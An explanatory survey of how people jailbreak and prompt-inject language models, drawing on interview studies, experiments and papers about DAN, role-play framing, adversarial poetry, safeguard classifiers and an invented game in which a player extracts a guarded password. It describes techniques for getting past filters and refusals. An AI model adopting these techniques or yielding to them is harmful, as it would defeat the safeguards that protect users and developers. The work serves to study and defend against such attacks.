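# How people learn to manipulate language models, and how they share what they learn

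## Language models, their safeguards and the people who attack them

Jailbreaking a language model means writing an input that gets the model to do something its safety training or its rules forbid. The practice took off in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and users began posting screenshots of answers the company had meant it to withhold. By April 2023, the press was covering jailbreaking as a hobby. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023) gave a mild example of the refusals users were trying to get around, in which ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock on the ground that doing so is illegal. People have since turned the hobby into contests, academic research, paid work and crime. Most of the skill lies in choosing words, and understanding why words can be enough requires knowing how a chatbot produces its answers and what safeguards its developer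 has added.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are often pieces of words. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Everything it takes into account at each step makes up its context window. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), this gives the model a wide range of capabilities, including some the developer does not want it to have. After this training, the model is also not good at conversation. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since its training text also contains lists of questions.

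To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on text laid out as conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which shows whether it comes from OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the assistant. The model writes only the assistant's part. Role tags in the text mark where each message starts and whose it is, but the conversation is still one long run of tokens that the model continues.

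Safety training belongs to this later stage. Developers show the model examples of good answers and good refusals, then reward it for answers that human judges prefer, until it reliably declines certain requests. This changes what the model tends to write but doesn't necessarily remove what it learned earlier. NIST warns that attackers can target the safety training to recover the capabilities it was meant to curb.

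OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Attackers deliberately look for such situations, which ordinary users encounter by accident.

### The layers around the model

The first thing a developer adds is usually a system prompt: instructions placed before the user's text, which the user normally can't see. A bank's might tell the model to be polite, to discuss only the bank's own products and to keep the instructions to itself. (OpenAI calls these developer instructions, and keeps the word "system" for its own.)

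Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's. Default habits, such as avoiding swearing, rank below these, and a user can override them by, for example, asking the model to play a realistic pirate. Quoted text and the output of tools have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The model should therefore tell a rude joke about the user if the user asks for one, but it should refuse to help with a bomb whatever else the conversation contains.

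The model has to learn this ranking, and it applies it imperfectly. According to NIST, many security weaknesses of language models arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The agency compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. A model likewise has to distinguish instructions from data in its context window.

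Some developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate models that read what goes in or comes out and block what they judge harmful. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and that attackers got past it by making each look harmless on its own. The replacement reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. That worked better but took about 50% more computing power, so the team added a lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of the traffic in one version. The first check can tolerate many false alarms because each one leads to a second look rather than a refusal.

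In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing, so it adds almost no computation. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many forbidden requests) that could draw out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but experts working outside the company's bounty programme did break an earlier two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The classifiers in these tests also looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not flag a question about lock-picking, and the response would depend mostly on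 the model's own training.

Besides the classifiers, the company has monitoring and usage policies that it can enforce against an account. Security specialists call this layering of independent safeguards defence-in-depth. Its record so far is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often than before, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent, but an attack success rate still means little until one knows what counts as an attempt.

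### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

Writers on the subject often use these three terms loosely, and they do overlap.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce something its rules forbid. For example, a user who asks how to pick a lock and is refused might recast the question as a scene in a heist novel and receive a working explanation. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits the word to attempts to obtain harmful content, such as instructions for weapons. The wider sense used here is more useful for a history of jailbreaking, since many jailbreakers have only wanted something as mild as a rude poem.

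Prompt injection is text that makes a model ignore its developer's or user's instructions and follow the attacker's. For example, a restaurant owner might hide a sentence on a review page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to praise the soup. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the reviews and it praises the soup because of the hidden text, it has broken no safety rule, but it has followed the owner's instruction instead of the user's. This injection is indirect because the text is in something the model reads. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding text, for instance to make a shop's chatbot answer everything in limericks against the shop's instructions. An injection can also contain a jailbreak, which is one reason people confuse the two terms.

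Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually so that someone can fix them. A bank might pay a tester to get its chatbot to promise an interest rate that the bank doesn't offer, and to tell the engineers what worked. The tester may well use jailbreaks and injections. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise the usual AI version in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out bad behaviour, and analyse what they find. People who had done red teaming in other fields often complained to them that prompting a model is a limited version of the original practice, which also examines the organisation around a system and the routines that let it fail.

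### Why beginners can do it

Breaking into a computer system used to take technical knowledge. Removing a manufacturer's controls from a phone required it, and so did earlier research attacks on image classifiers, which relied on changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Some tricks were easy, such as disguising words to get past a spam filter, but they achieved little.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), based on interviews with 28 practitioners, points out that people attacking chatbots now both write their attacks and read the results in ordinary language. A beginner can see at once whether a refusal has turned into an answer, and so can try a different wording straight away. One interviewee challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers out of a model, as a game. The paper also cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants,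 in which people with no special training managed to jailbreak models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

Anyone can still start attacking language models, but a beginner probably won't get far against the best-defended systems. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's older classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, taking an average of 27 hours for each. Against the first version of the replacement, they found one, after 100 hours. Anyone can also tell that a model has answered, but judging whether the answer is any good may take an expert, and a jailbreaker without that expertise may mistake a fluent wrong answer for a success. When the same team ran a hard set of science questions through two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to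 49% under one and 32% under the other.

### Who attacks models, and what they want

Here, "attacker" means anyone who tries to get a model past its instructions or rules, for whatever reason. It is a security term and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Singh and colleagues note that people in the field sometimes use the language of attack to describe actual malice and sometimes to describe any deliberate effort to see how a model behaves under strain.

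Most people who attack language models are probably just curious users. They meet a refusal, find it silly or intriguing, and try to get around it. The Star reported that Burrell, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, thinks jailbreaks can give people a sense of control over a new technology.

Hobbyists go further and spend evenings at it. Those Inie and colleagues spoke to talked mostly about curiosity and fun, and some enjoyed the attention a good screenshot brings. Several were also worried, and one wanted the public to understand that a company's controls break down "when faced with a clever opponent". Competitors just want to win. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the organisers hide a secret that players must extract from a model, or specify an output they must make it produce, so success is unambiguous.

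Academics want findings that hold for more than one model and for more than a short time. Paid testers want the fee, and their clients want a list of faults before a malicious attacker finds them. These groups overlap, since hobbyists get hired and professionals also attack models for fun in their spare time. One interviewee worked unpaid because "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Criminals attack language models to use their abilities or to get at whatever they can access. NIST sorts attackers' goals into four kinds: putting a system out of action, making it perform incorrectly, extracting private information, and misusing it for things its owner has blocked. The criminal trade in jailbreaks mainly serves the last of these goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reports of malicious actors using AI for cyberattacks had become more frequent and more detailed over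 the preceding year. Some of that increase may be due to better reporting, since more developers now publish what they catch.

### How common jailbreaking is among ordinary users

People who give interviews and enter contests are keener than most users. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a broader group in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless and incomplete responses, they had 906 regular users.

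Of these, 231, or about a quarter, had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused, and half of those had done it more than once. Trying again seems to be the normal reaction to a refusal, since only 351 people reported ever being refused and about two in three of them tried to get round it.

The question was broad. It covered failed attempts as well as successful ones, and someone who had only rephrased a request could truthfully say yes. The researchers chose this wording because people may jailbreak without knowing the word for it. The figures are also self-reported and describe the chatbots of 2024.

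Many people gave more than one reason. Similar numbers wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits (129 people), have fun (121) or get a particular piece of information (120). One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another was sure that the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe it better. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 25% of US adults said they used chatbots for fun or entertainment.

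Men were much more likely than women to have tried jailbreaking. The 231 people who had tried included 168 men and 60 women, about a third of the men in the sample and a sixth of the women. Age made no significant difference. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots jailbroke more, and so did the newest and longest-standing users compared with those in between. When Grosse and Ebert put the traits together in a single regression, none of them predicted who would try. This is surprising given the gap between men and women, and they suspect that overlap between some of the traits, such as skill with chatbots and skill with technology generally, may have obscured their effects.

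## How one attacker builds an intuition for a model

Many people have tried to get round a refusal, but few keep at it long enough to become good. Those who do have a fair idea what to try next when they see a refusal, but often can't state the rule they are following. Psychologists call this tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. It exists in most crafts. A baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready but struggle to describe the feeling to an apprentice. The fullest account of how attackers acquire this knowledge comes from Inie and colleagues, who began their interviews when ChatGPT was only weeks old.

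### What practised attackers showed their interviewers

The team held its 28 interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people who posted most about attacking models, then asked each one who else to interview. The interviewees included a distinguished engineer, an artist, a game designer, several academics and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. By the end, new interviews added little to the earlier ones.

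Inie and colleagues at first planned only to ask questions. After one interview they realised that concrete examples would make the conversations much more productive, so they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. Someone who can't state a rule may still mutter that a reply looks odd, and an interviewer who is watching can ask why. The live demonstrations therefore gave the team some of the benefits of both observation and interviews. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a later study based on 22 interviews, explains that observation helps to uncover tacit skill, while interviews are better at bringing out people's reasons.

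The researchers collected almost 27 hours of video and built their theory from it by tagging more than 2,000 passages and grouping the tags. The interviewees didn't agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. The team also counted at least 18 rarer terms, including scrying and spellcasting.

The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" because of five features they found in the interviews. The activity is limit-seeking, meaning attackers look for the limits of what a model will do and try to exceed them. It is non-malicious, and people write the attacks manually. It is also a team effort, since people constantly borrow from one another. It takes what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, a readiness to mix things together and see what happens without knowing why.

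Two of these features are largely due to how the team chose its interviewees. It looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and it acknowledges that nobody was likely to confess to a crime on a recorded call. It was also interested in handwritten attacks from the start. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about criminals or people who automate their attacks. They are also mostly evidence about men, who made up 24 of the 28 interviewees. The team approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and only four agreed to talk.

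The alchemist mindset best shows how the skill forms. Several interviewees had given up trying to explain the models and half-jokingly talked about magic instead. One thought the joke was useful because it stopped people from believing their own hype. Another said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete".

### Fortresses, objects and spells

Attackers usually can't see inside the model, so they reason by comparison. Inie and colleagues collected the metaphors people used. The most common was a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. The next most common was an object in space that you can push around, back into a corner or knock over. Others included a vehicle to steer, a material to bend and a deity to invoke.

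Each metaphor suggests a different next move. An attacker who sees a refusal as a wall will look for a gap, perhaps by putting the request in a form the safeguards don't recognise. One interviewee described bypassing the model's "net" by distracting the model with another task that had its own priorities, so that it might fulfil the request as part of that task. An attacker who pictures an object is more likely to push, asking for a little more each time and noting where the model starts to resist.

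One interviewee pictured a landscape and worried about getting stuck on a local maximum, a mathematical term for a hilltop that isn't the highest. In an attack, this is a prompt that no small change will improve, although a completely different wording would do better. The way out is to abandon the prompt and start with a different one.

The study's title comes from comparing a prompt to a spell. One interviewee said you have to summon the thing before you can will it to do anything. In practice, the first part of the prompt sets a scene or describes a task, and the command follows. The same person said attackers don't have a toolbox, because people know what their tools do, and that a pile of powders and potions seemed a closer comparison.

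The grouping of metaphors is the researchers' own, and they did not test whether people who imagine a fortress attack differently from people who imagine a demon. Some interviewees switched freely between metaphors, and one spoke of pushing the model, hijacking it and moving down a slope. The metaphors were probably more useful for coming up with the next idea than as theories of how a model works.

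### Learning in the middle of an attack

Most of the hobbyists planned very little and worked out their strategy as they went along. They usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described going into a sort of trance and spending an hour or two on something they hadn't meant to try.

Inie and colleagues connect this with "reflection-in-action", a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. In Schön's account, a practitioner who meets an unfamiliar case treats it as unique and experiments on it. With a single experiment, the practitioner can explore the case, try to bring about a desired change, and test a hunch about what is going on. For example, a doctor who adjusts a patient's dose is both treating the patient and testing the diagnosis.

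Attacks on models suit this way of working because attackers have no complete list of possible solutions to go through and no clear finishing point. They stop when the output seems good enough. One interviewee attributed much of the skill to "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work".

### A worked example: the guarded password

Practice games make the process easier to see. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes one called Gandalf, in which a model has a secret word in its system prompt and an instruction not to reveal it. Extra checks examine the player's message and the model's reply, and each attempt is one message and one reply. The game below is invented and allows longer conversations.

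Suppose a chatbot plays a castle librarian and its secret password is "marmalade". A player called Ruth knows there is a password, but not what else protects it.

Ruth begins by asking what word the librarian is guarding. The reply is polite and in character. The librarian has sworn an oath and can't tell her. She then asks how many letters the password has, and gets only a line saying that the request is not allowed. The two refusals are so different that they may have different causes. The second may have been triggered by the question about letters, or by the word "password", which her first message didn't contain.

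To find out, she asks about the letters again, changing only "password" to "secret". The courteous librarian returns, still refusing. As a check, she asks a harmless question, whether medieval libraries used passwords, and gets the bare line. Ruth concludes that a filter is scanning her messages for the word "password", and she avoids it from then on.

That leaves the model itself. Ruth rephrases her question several times, and the refusals get shorter. Soon the librarian won't even give the library's opening hours. Ruth guesses that the earlier refusals are causing the new ones. They are all in the context window, and the most likely continuation of a long run of refusals is another refusal. So she starts a new conversation, as the interviewees did. The study calls this technique "clean slate". One interviewee gave the example of a story in which werewolves have appeared, where the only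 remedy is to "undo until there are no more werewolves".

In the new conversation, Ruth asks the librarian for a riddle whose answer is the secret, with the answer printed underneath. The reply starts to appear, then the bare line replaces it. This is the most useful failure so far, because the model was apparently willing to answer and something removed the answer afterwards, presumably a second filter that looks for the secret word in the output. She asks for the riddle again without the answer. The librarian describes a bitter orange thing that people spread on toast, and Ruth guesses the word.

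The riddle may well fail in the next game, but Ruth has also learned to look at a refusal's wording and timing and ask which part of the system produced it. After fifty games she would probably do this without noticing, so an interviewer would have to watch her play to find out that she did it.

Chance makes real attacks harder to interpret than this one. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so a message that fails once may succeed on another try. If a message works one time in five, a player who tries it only once will wrongly discard it four times out of five. Even three tries will all fail about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A careful player therefore repeats a message several times before deciding that it doesn't work. Successes can also mislead. One interviewee mentioned people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and announce that the model is 12%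 toxic, when the figure applies only to that prompt.

Some interviewees wrote their own system prompts, each with a rule or a secret in it, and then attacked them. Since they knew what the model was supposed to withhold, they could tell a real leak from an invented one and see how much weight the model gave to different instructions.

### The repertoire, and how quickly it goes out of date

Inie and colleagues identified 35 techniques from the demonstrations and conversations, and sorted them into 12 strategies and five groups. Most of the technique names came from the interviewees, while the researchers named the strategies and groups.

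| Group | Strategies | General idea | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Change the form of the text, from its tone to the kind of language it is in | 15 |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Use moves that might work on a person, including innocent-looking questions that draw out bias | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Describe a place where other rules apply | 3 |
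| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; role-playing | Borrow a familiar genre, plot or character | 7 |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Exploit randomness and fresh starts, or ask the model itself for ideas | 5 |

The boundaries between strategies are loose. One technique appears under two strategies, and attackers often combine several. Ruth, for example, tried her riddle, a change of genre, after a clean slate. The list also covers only what these 28 people mentioned or demonstrated. Even so, the researchers found that most of its categories overlapped with those in lists other teams had published in the meantime.

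The individual techniques have lasted less well. The interviewees knew their prompts were fragile, and during the study they saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. By the time the study appeared in a journal in January 2025, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. This was partly because the community shared its techniques openly, so developers could read the same posts as everyone else.

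Strategies go out of date more slowly than techniques. A technique is something specific to try, such as a particular character or turn of phrase, and once a developer has seen it, they can train the model to refuse it. A strategy is the idea behind the technique, plus some sense of when and why to use it. Strategies are harder to block because they often depend on abilities that customers want. For example, a developer could fairly easily stop a model from playing one notorious character, but a model that refused to play any villain would be of little use to a novelist.

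Riley Goodside, one of the study's participants, had pointed out that the classic form of prompt injection seemed to have no effect on Anthropic's model. Another interviewee cited this and wondered whether the attack had worked only from early to late 2022. The broader strategy has lasted longer than that, and attackers are still finding new forms of prompt injection. The same interviewee expected attacks that exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate to keep working longer than those that simply order the model to ignore its instructions.

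For someone learning to attack models, a feel for strategies therefore stays useful longer than a collection of prompts, which quickly goes out of date. But that feel also needs updating. In the winter of 2022–23, one interviewee could not think of a time their team had failed to make a model misbehave. Someone with that confidence would soon have to revise it when attacking the best-defended systems of 2026.

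What people practise also depends on whom they work for. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of professional red teamers, found that their strategies reflected their employers' priorities and constraints as well as their own creativity. A professional may have to work through a list of harms rather than follow a hunch as a hobbyist can.

### Treating the model as a person

Attackers learn many of their techniques from dealing with people. One interviewee wrote prompts as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who was not allowed to ask questions, then worked backwards from each fault in the result. The jailbreaker Valen Tagliabue also describes using psychology to attack models. This plausibly works because models learn from text written by people, in which flattery, urgency and appeals to authority often get results. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass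 AI safeguards* describes research at Wharton's Generative AI Labs suggesting that models may be vulnerable to many of the tactics that persuade people.

People can quickly take to manipulating a model. In *Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 22 people played a game in which they posed as a missing scientist and tried to get an AI character to reveal a laboratory's secrets. The character is proud, guarded and often dismissive. Players told it stories and tried to build an emotional rapport with it, and afterwards they thought of several kinds of real deception, such as phishing and impersonation. But the game encouraged this behaviour by giving players someone to impersonate and a personality to work on, so they might not have behaved the same way with a plain chatbot.

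A person who has caught someone lying will be suspicious the next day, but a chatbot with no memory between conversations starts each one without any information about earlier attempts. The attacker can therefore repeat a failed deception with one detail changed, as often as the service allows.

### Whether expertise makes a difference

If practice produces skill, experienced people should do better than beginners at the same task. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 men and 42 women who had all used ChatGPT, recruited through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers balanced the sample so that half were "novices" (5 or below) and half were "experts" (6 or above). Half of each group worked unaided and the other half could ask ChatGPT to help write their attacks, which made four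 groups of 23.

Every participant was asked to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but each had to be in a separate conversation. Human annotators then scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, and the researchers looked at each participant's best and total scores.

The experts did better on both measures. They were more likely to reach a best score of 2 or 3, whereas some novices got only refusals. But many novices succeeded too.

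Novices and experts differed most clearly in their approach. Of the 46 novices, 39 simply asked for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and this never worked. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. The experts mostly skipped this stage, and 41 of them adapted jailbreaks already in circulation. Their expertise therefore lay partly in knowing what wouldn't work and partly in knowing other people's jailbreaks.

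Relying on that stock may have narrowed their thinking. The novices' attempts were more varied. Some novices presented the request as a way of keeping someone safe, an approach the researchers had not seen in the 448 jailbreaks they collected online. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

The jailbreaks in circulation also failed more often than they worked. When Yu and colleagues tested their collection on three models, the average success rate for each family of jailbreak was between 20% and 29%. They had already left out prompts that forum users had voted down, and they counted any reply that wasn't an outright refusal as a success, however useless it was. Someone who had collected many well-known jailbreaks would still have needed judgement to choose and adapt one.

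Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores (p = 0.12). The researchers take this as a sign that people can manage without it. They may be right, but with only 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nine participants also used the help badly, asking ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, which it refused to do.

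A further test suggests that an AI assistant's main advantage may be that it can keep rewriting a failing prompt for far longer than most people would. The researchers took 766 of the participants' failed attempts and had a model rewrite each one for up to 100 rounds. Of these, 729 eventually worked. The other 37 were short, simple requests from the early, direct stage of people's attempts.

It is hard to judge from this experiment how much expertise matters. Participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or more, so most of the "experts" probably had much less expertise than the practitioners whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. The total score also reflects persistence as well as skill, because people who kept going had more chances to add to it. GPT-3.5 was a fairly easy target, and GPT-4 was more resistant in the researchers' own tests. Experience may matter more against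 a system that takes days to break than against one that a beginner can beat in a single sitting.

The instructions may also have affected the result. The researchers explained to participants what a jailbreak was but showed them no examples, to avoid influencing what they wrote. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such choices in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises in 45 versions and gave each version to a model acting as the attacker, for a total of 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. People may not respond to instructions as models do, but a novice who had seen two or three examples might well have skipped the direct request and started where the experts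 did.

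## Role-play and fictional framing

In early 2023, the jailbreak a novice was most likely to have seen was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users told ChatGPT to play DAN, an AI character without ChatGPT's rules. DAN's inventor was a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he got the idea from a Reddit forum where people were showing each other how to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl".

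*Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that while others on the forum were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, Walker wanted a neutral one because he thought the restrictions were also blocking harmless content. He tested his first prompt for about an hour and a half and posted it in December 2022. Its character, DAN, would discuss Hitler, say the CIA killed Kennedy and give the date of the singularity to the minute. DAN had the same information as ChatGPT but was more willing to make things up.

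Within days, some users found that DAN had begun refusing questions, including ones about covid-19. They suspected that OpenAI was responsible. The company was updating ChatGPT weekly but declined to comment on DAN. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so version 5.0 turned the role into a game in which DAN lost points for breaking character and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but many reported that it worked. The computer scientist Luis Ceze told The Washington Post that the model wasn't thinking, only finding the most likely next words. The most likely response to a death threat is that of a frightened person who obeys.

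### Characters, worlds and genres

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter used many frames besides DAN. Some invented characters with specific beliefs. One asked what someone with a particular belief would argue, instead of asking for the arguments directly. Others described places with different rules, such as a Roman arena, where the aim is to kill an opponent, or an imaginary computer on which any web page exists if the user says it does.

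Changing the genre of a request could be enough to make a model comply. One interviewee got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem. Another described attackers taking over an existing story. A proposed safeguard had a model imagine the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky checking each prompt, and the attackers continued the story by having him die of a heart attack. The interviewee said the security check was only a narrative to the model.

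Fictional frames also failed at times. One interviewee wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax but got a scene in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged.

People mostly found these frames by playing around. One interviewee had performed improvised comedy and treated attacking models as another form of it, and another said that swapping ideas in group chats was "exactly like improv". The comparison also fits the model, because improvisers learn to accept whatever their partner proposes, and a chatbot trained to follow instructions is unusually likely to do the same.

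Role-play is often the first trick a beginner learns, probably because almost everyone has played make-believe. Most of the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment began by asking directly for what they wanted, and a story is easy to try after that fails.

### Why a role changes the answer

A user who puts a request in a fictional frame is still asking for the same information. For example, the user might turn a question about picking locks into a scene from a heist novel, where an apprentice burglar asks the question and the model plays the experienced burglar teaching him. That character would answer, so to refuse, the model would have to break character and disobey the instruction to play the part.

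In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this problem competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means failing at the other two. In their account, DAN's long list of rules exploited the training to follow instructions. The prompt also told the chatbot to begin its replies in DAN's name, which made an answer in character the most natural continuation.

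They argued that more data or a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict. OpenAI based GPT-4's safety training on a method from an earlier model, InstructGPT. The method rewards a model for answers people prefer and penalizes it for moving too far from its original predictions. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned from its original training text, but it also means that even safety training involves a trade-off between refusing and continuing the text in the expected way.

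Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including simple controls, on 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red teaming. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when they came without a frame and 75% when playing AIM, a popular character from a jailbreak-sharing site. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97% as AIM. With another character, GPT-4 answered none of the requests when the character was described in the user's message, but 53% when the researchers put it in the system prompt, where instructions carry more authority.

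In a separate test, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and none when it was given the opposite instructions. The effect therefore came from what the instructions demanded rather than from the extra text alone.

This evidence was indirect because the researchers couldn't look inside either company's models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described competing objectives as part of a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

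### Looking inside models as they play a part

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations if its developer has published the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the numbers inside the model as it wrote, then looked for the main way these averages differed between roles.

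In all three models, roles differed mainly in how close they were to the model's default character, the helpful Assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to it, while bards and ghosts were far away. Much the same dimension appeared in Google's model before its chatbot training. So the Assistant is itself a role, and the developers assembled it largely from helpful human characters already present in the model. The researchers concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to this role.

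They then tried 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The personas produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. When the researchers stopped two of the models from moving unusually far from the Assistant, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that these jailbreaks work partly by moving the model out of its default role, though many of them still succeeded. Distance from the Assistant doesn't fully determine harm, since a demon persona gave more harmful answers than an angel persona that was about equally far away.

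One might suppose that a model absorbed in a role fails to notice that a request is harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found otherwise in four small open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's internal numbers for the two, with and without a role-play frame. The frames cut refusals from between 41% and 99%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to 10% or less. (For three of the models, the framed version also lacked a standard system message, which may account for some of the drop.)

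The researchers measured how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests remained under the frame, with 1 meaning all of it. When role-play defeated a refusal, the score in three of the models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. The models still detected the harm as they processed the request, but this had much less influence on how they started to reply.

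Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the parts of these frames separately and in combination. The scenario and the instructions about how to answer had much more effect together than separately, and adding a persona raised the rate of harmful answers by only another 12 percentage points on average. The persona that made DAN famous may therefore have mattered less than the scenario and instructions that came with it.

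### Whether verse alone weakens refusals

Poems help test whether genre matters by itself, because a poem need not give the model a role to play. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the poems worked. To check whether the result depended on skilled writing, the team also had a model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. The success rate rose from 8% for the prose to 43% for the verse.

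Requests written in verse succeeded 72% of the time against DeepSeek's models and 66% against Google's, but only 9% against OpenAI's and 5% against Anthropic's. Within some families, the smaller models refused more often. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that these models may not have been capable enough to understand what a poem was asking, in which case their resistance would disappear as they improved.

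In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in one open model, Qwen3-14B. It gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the verse. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and added or removed one poetic device at a time. When they removed the rhyme, the model switched to refusing for only five of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but only because the rhymes had replaced words that the model associated with harm. When the researchers put such words back into the poems, the model began refusing again.

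No single device explained the effect, which seemed to come from odd phrasing and missing warning words combined. The model's attention patterns distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly, so the effect didn't come from a failure to recognize the genre. Competing objectives explain this less well than they explain DAN. The effect looks more like a gap in safety training, which seldom included this kind of writing even though the model can understand it.

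Before that study, some of the same researchers had also tried fiction. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) sent 40 handmade stories to 26 models and succeeded 71% of the time. Anthropic's models were again the most resistant as a group, but 47.5% of the stories worked on them, compared with an average of 30% of the handmade poems. Each story came with a literary analysis task, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the genre from the effect of the task.

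### How much safety training has fixed

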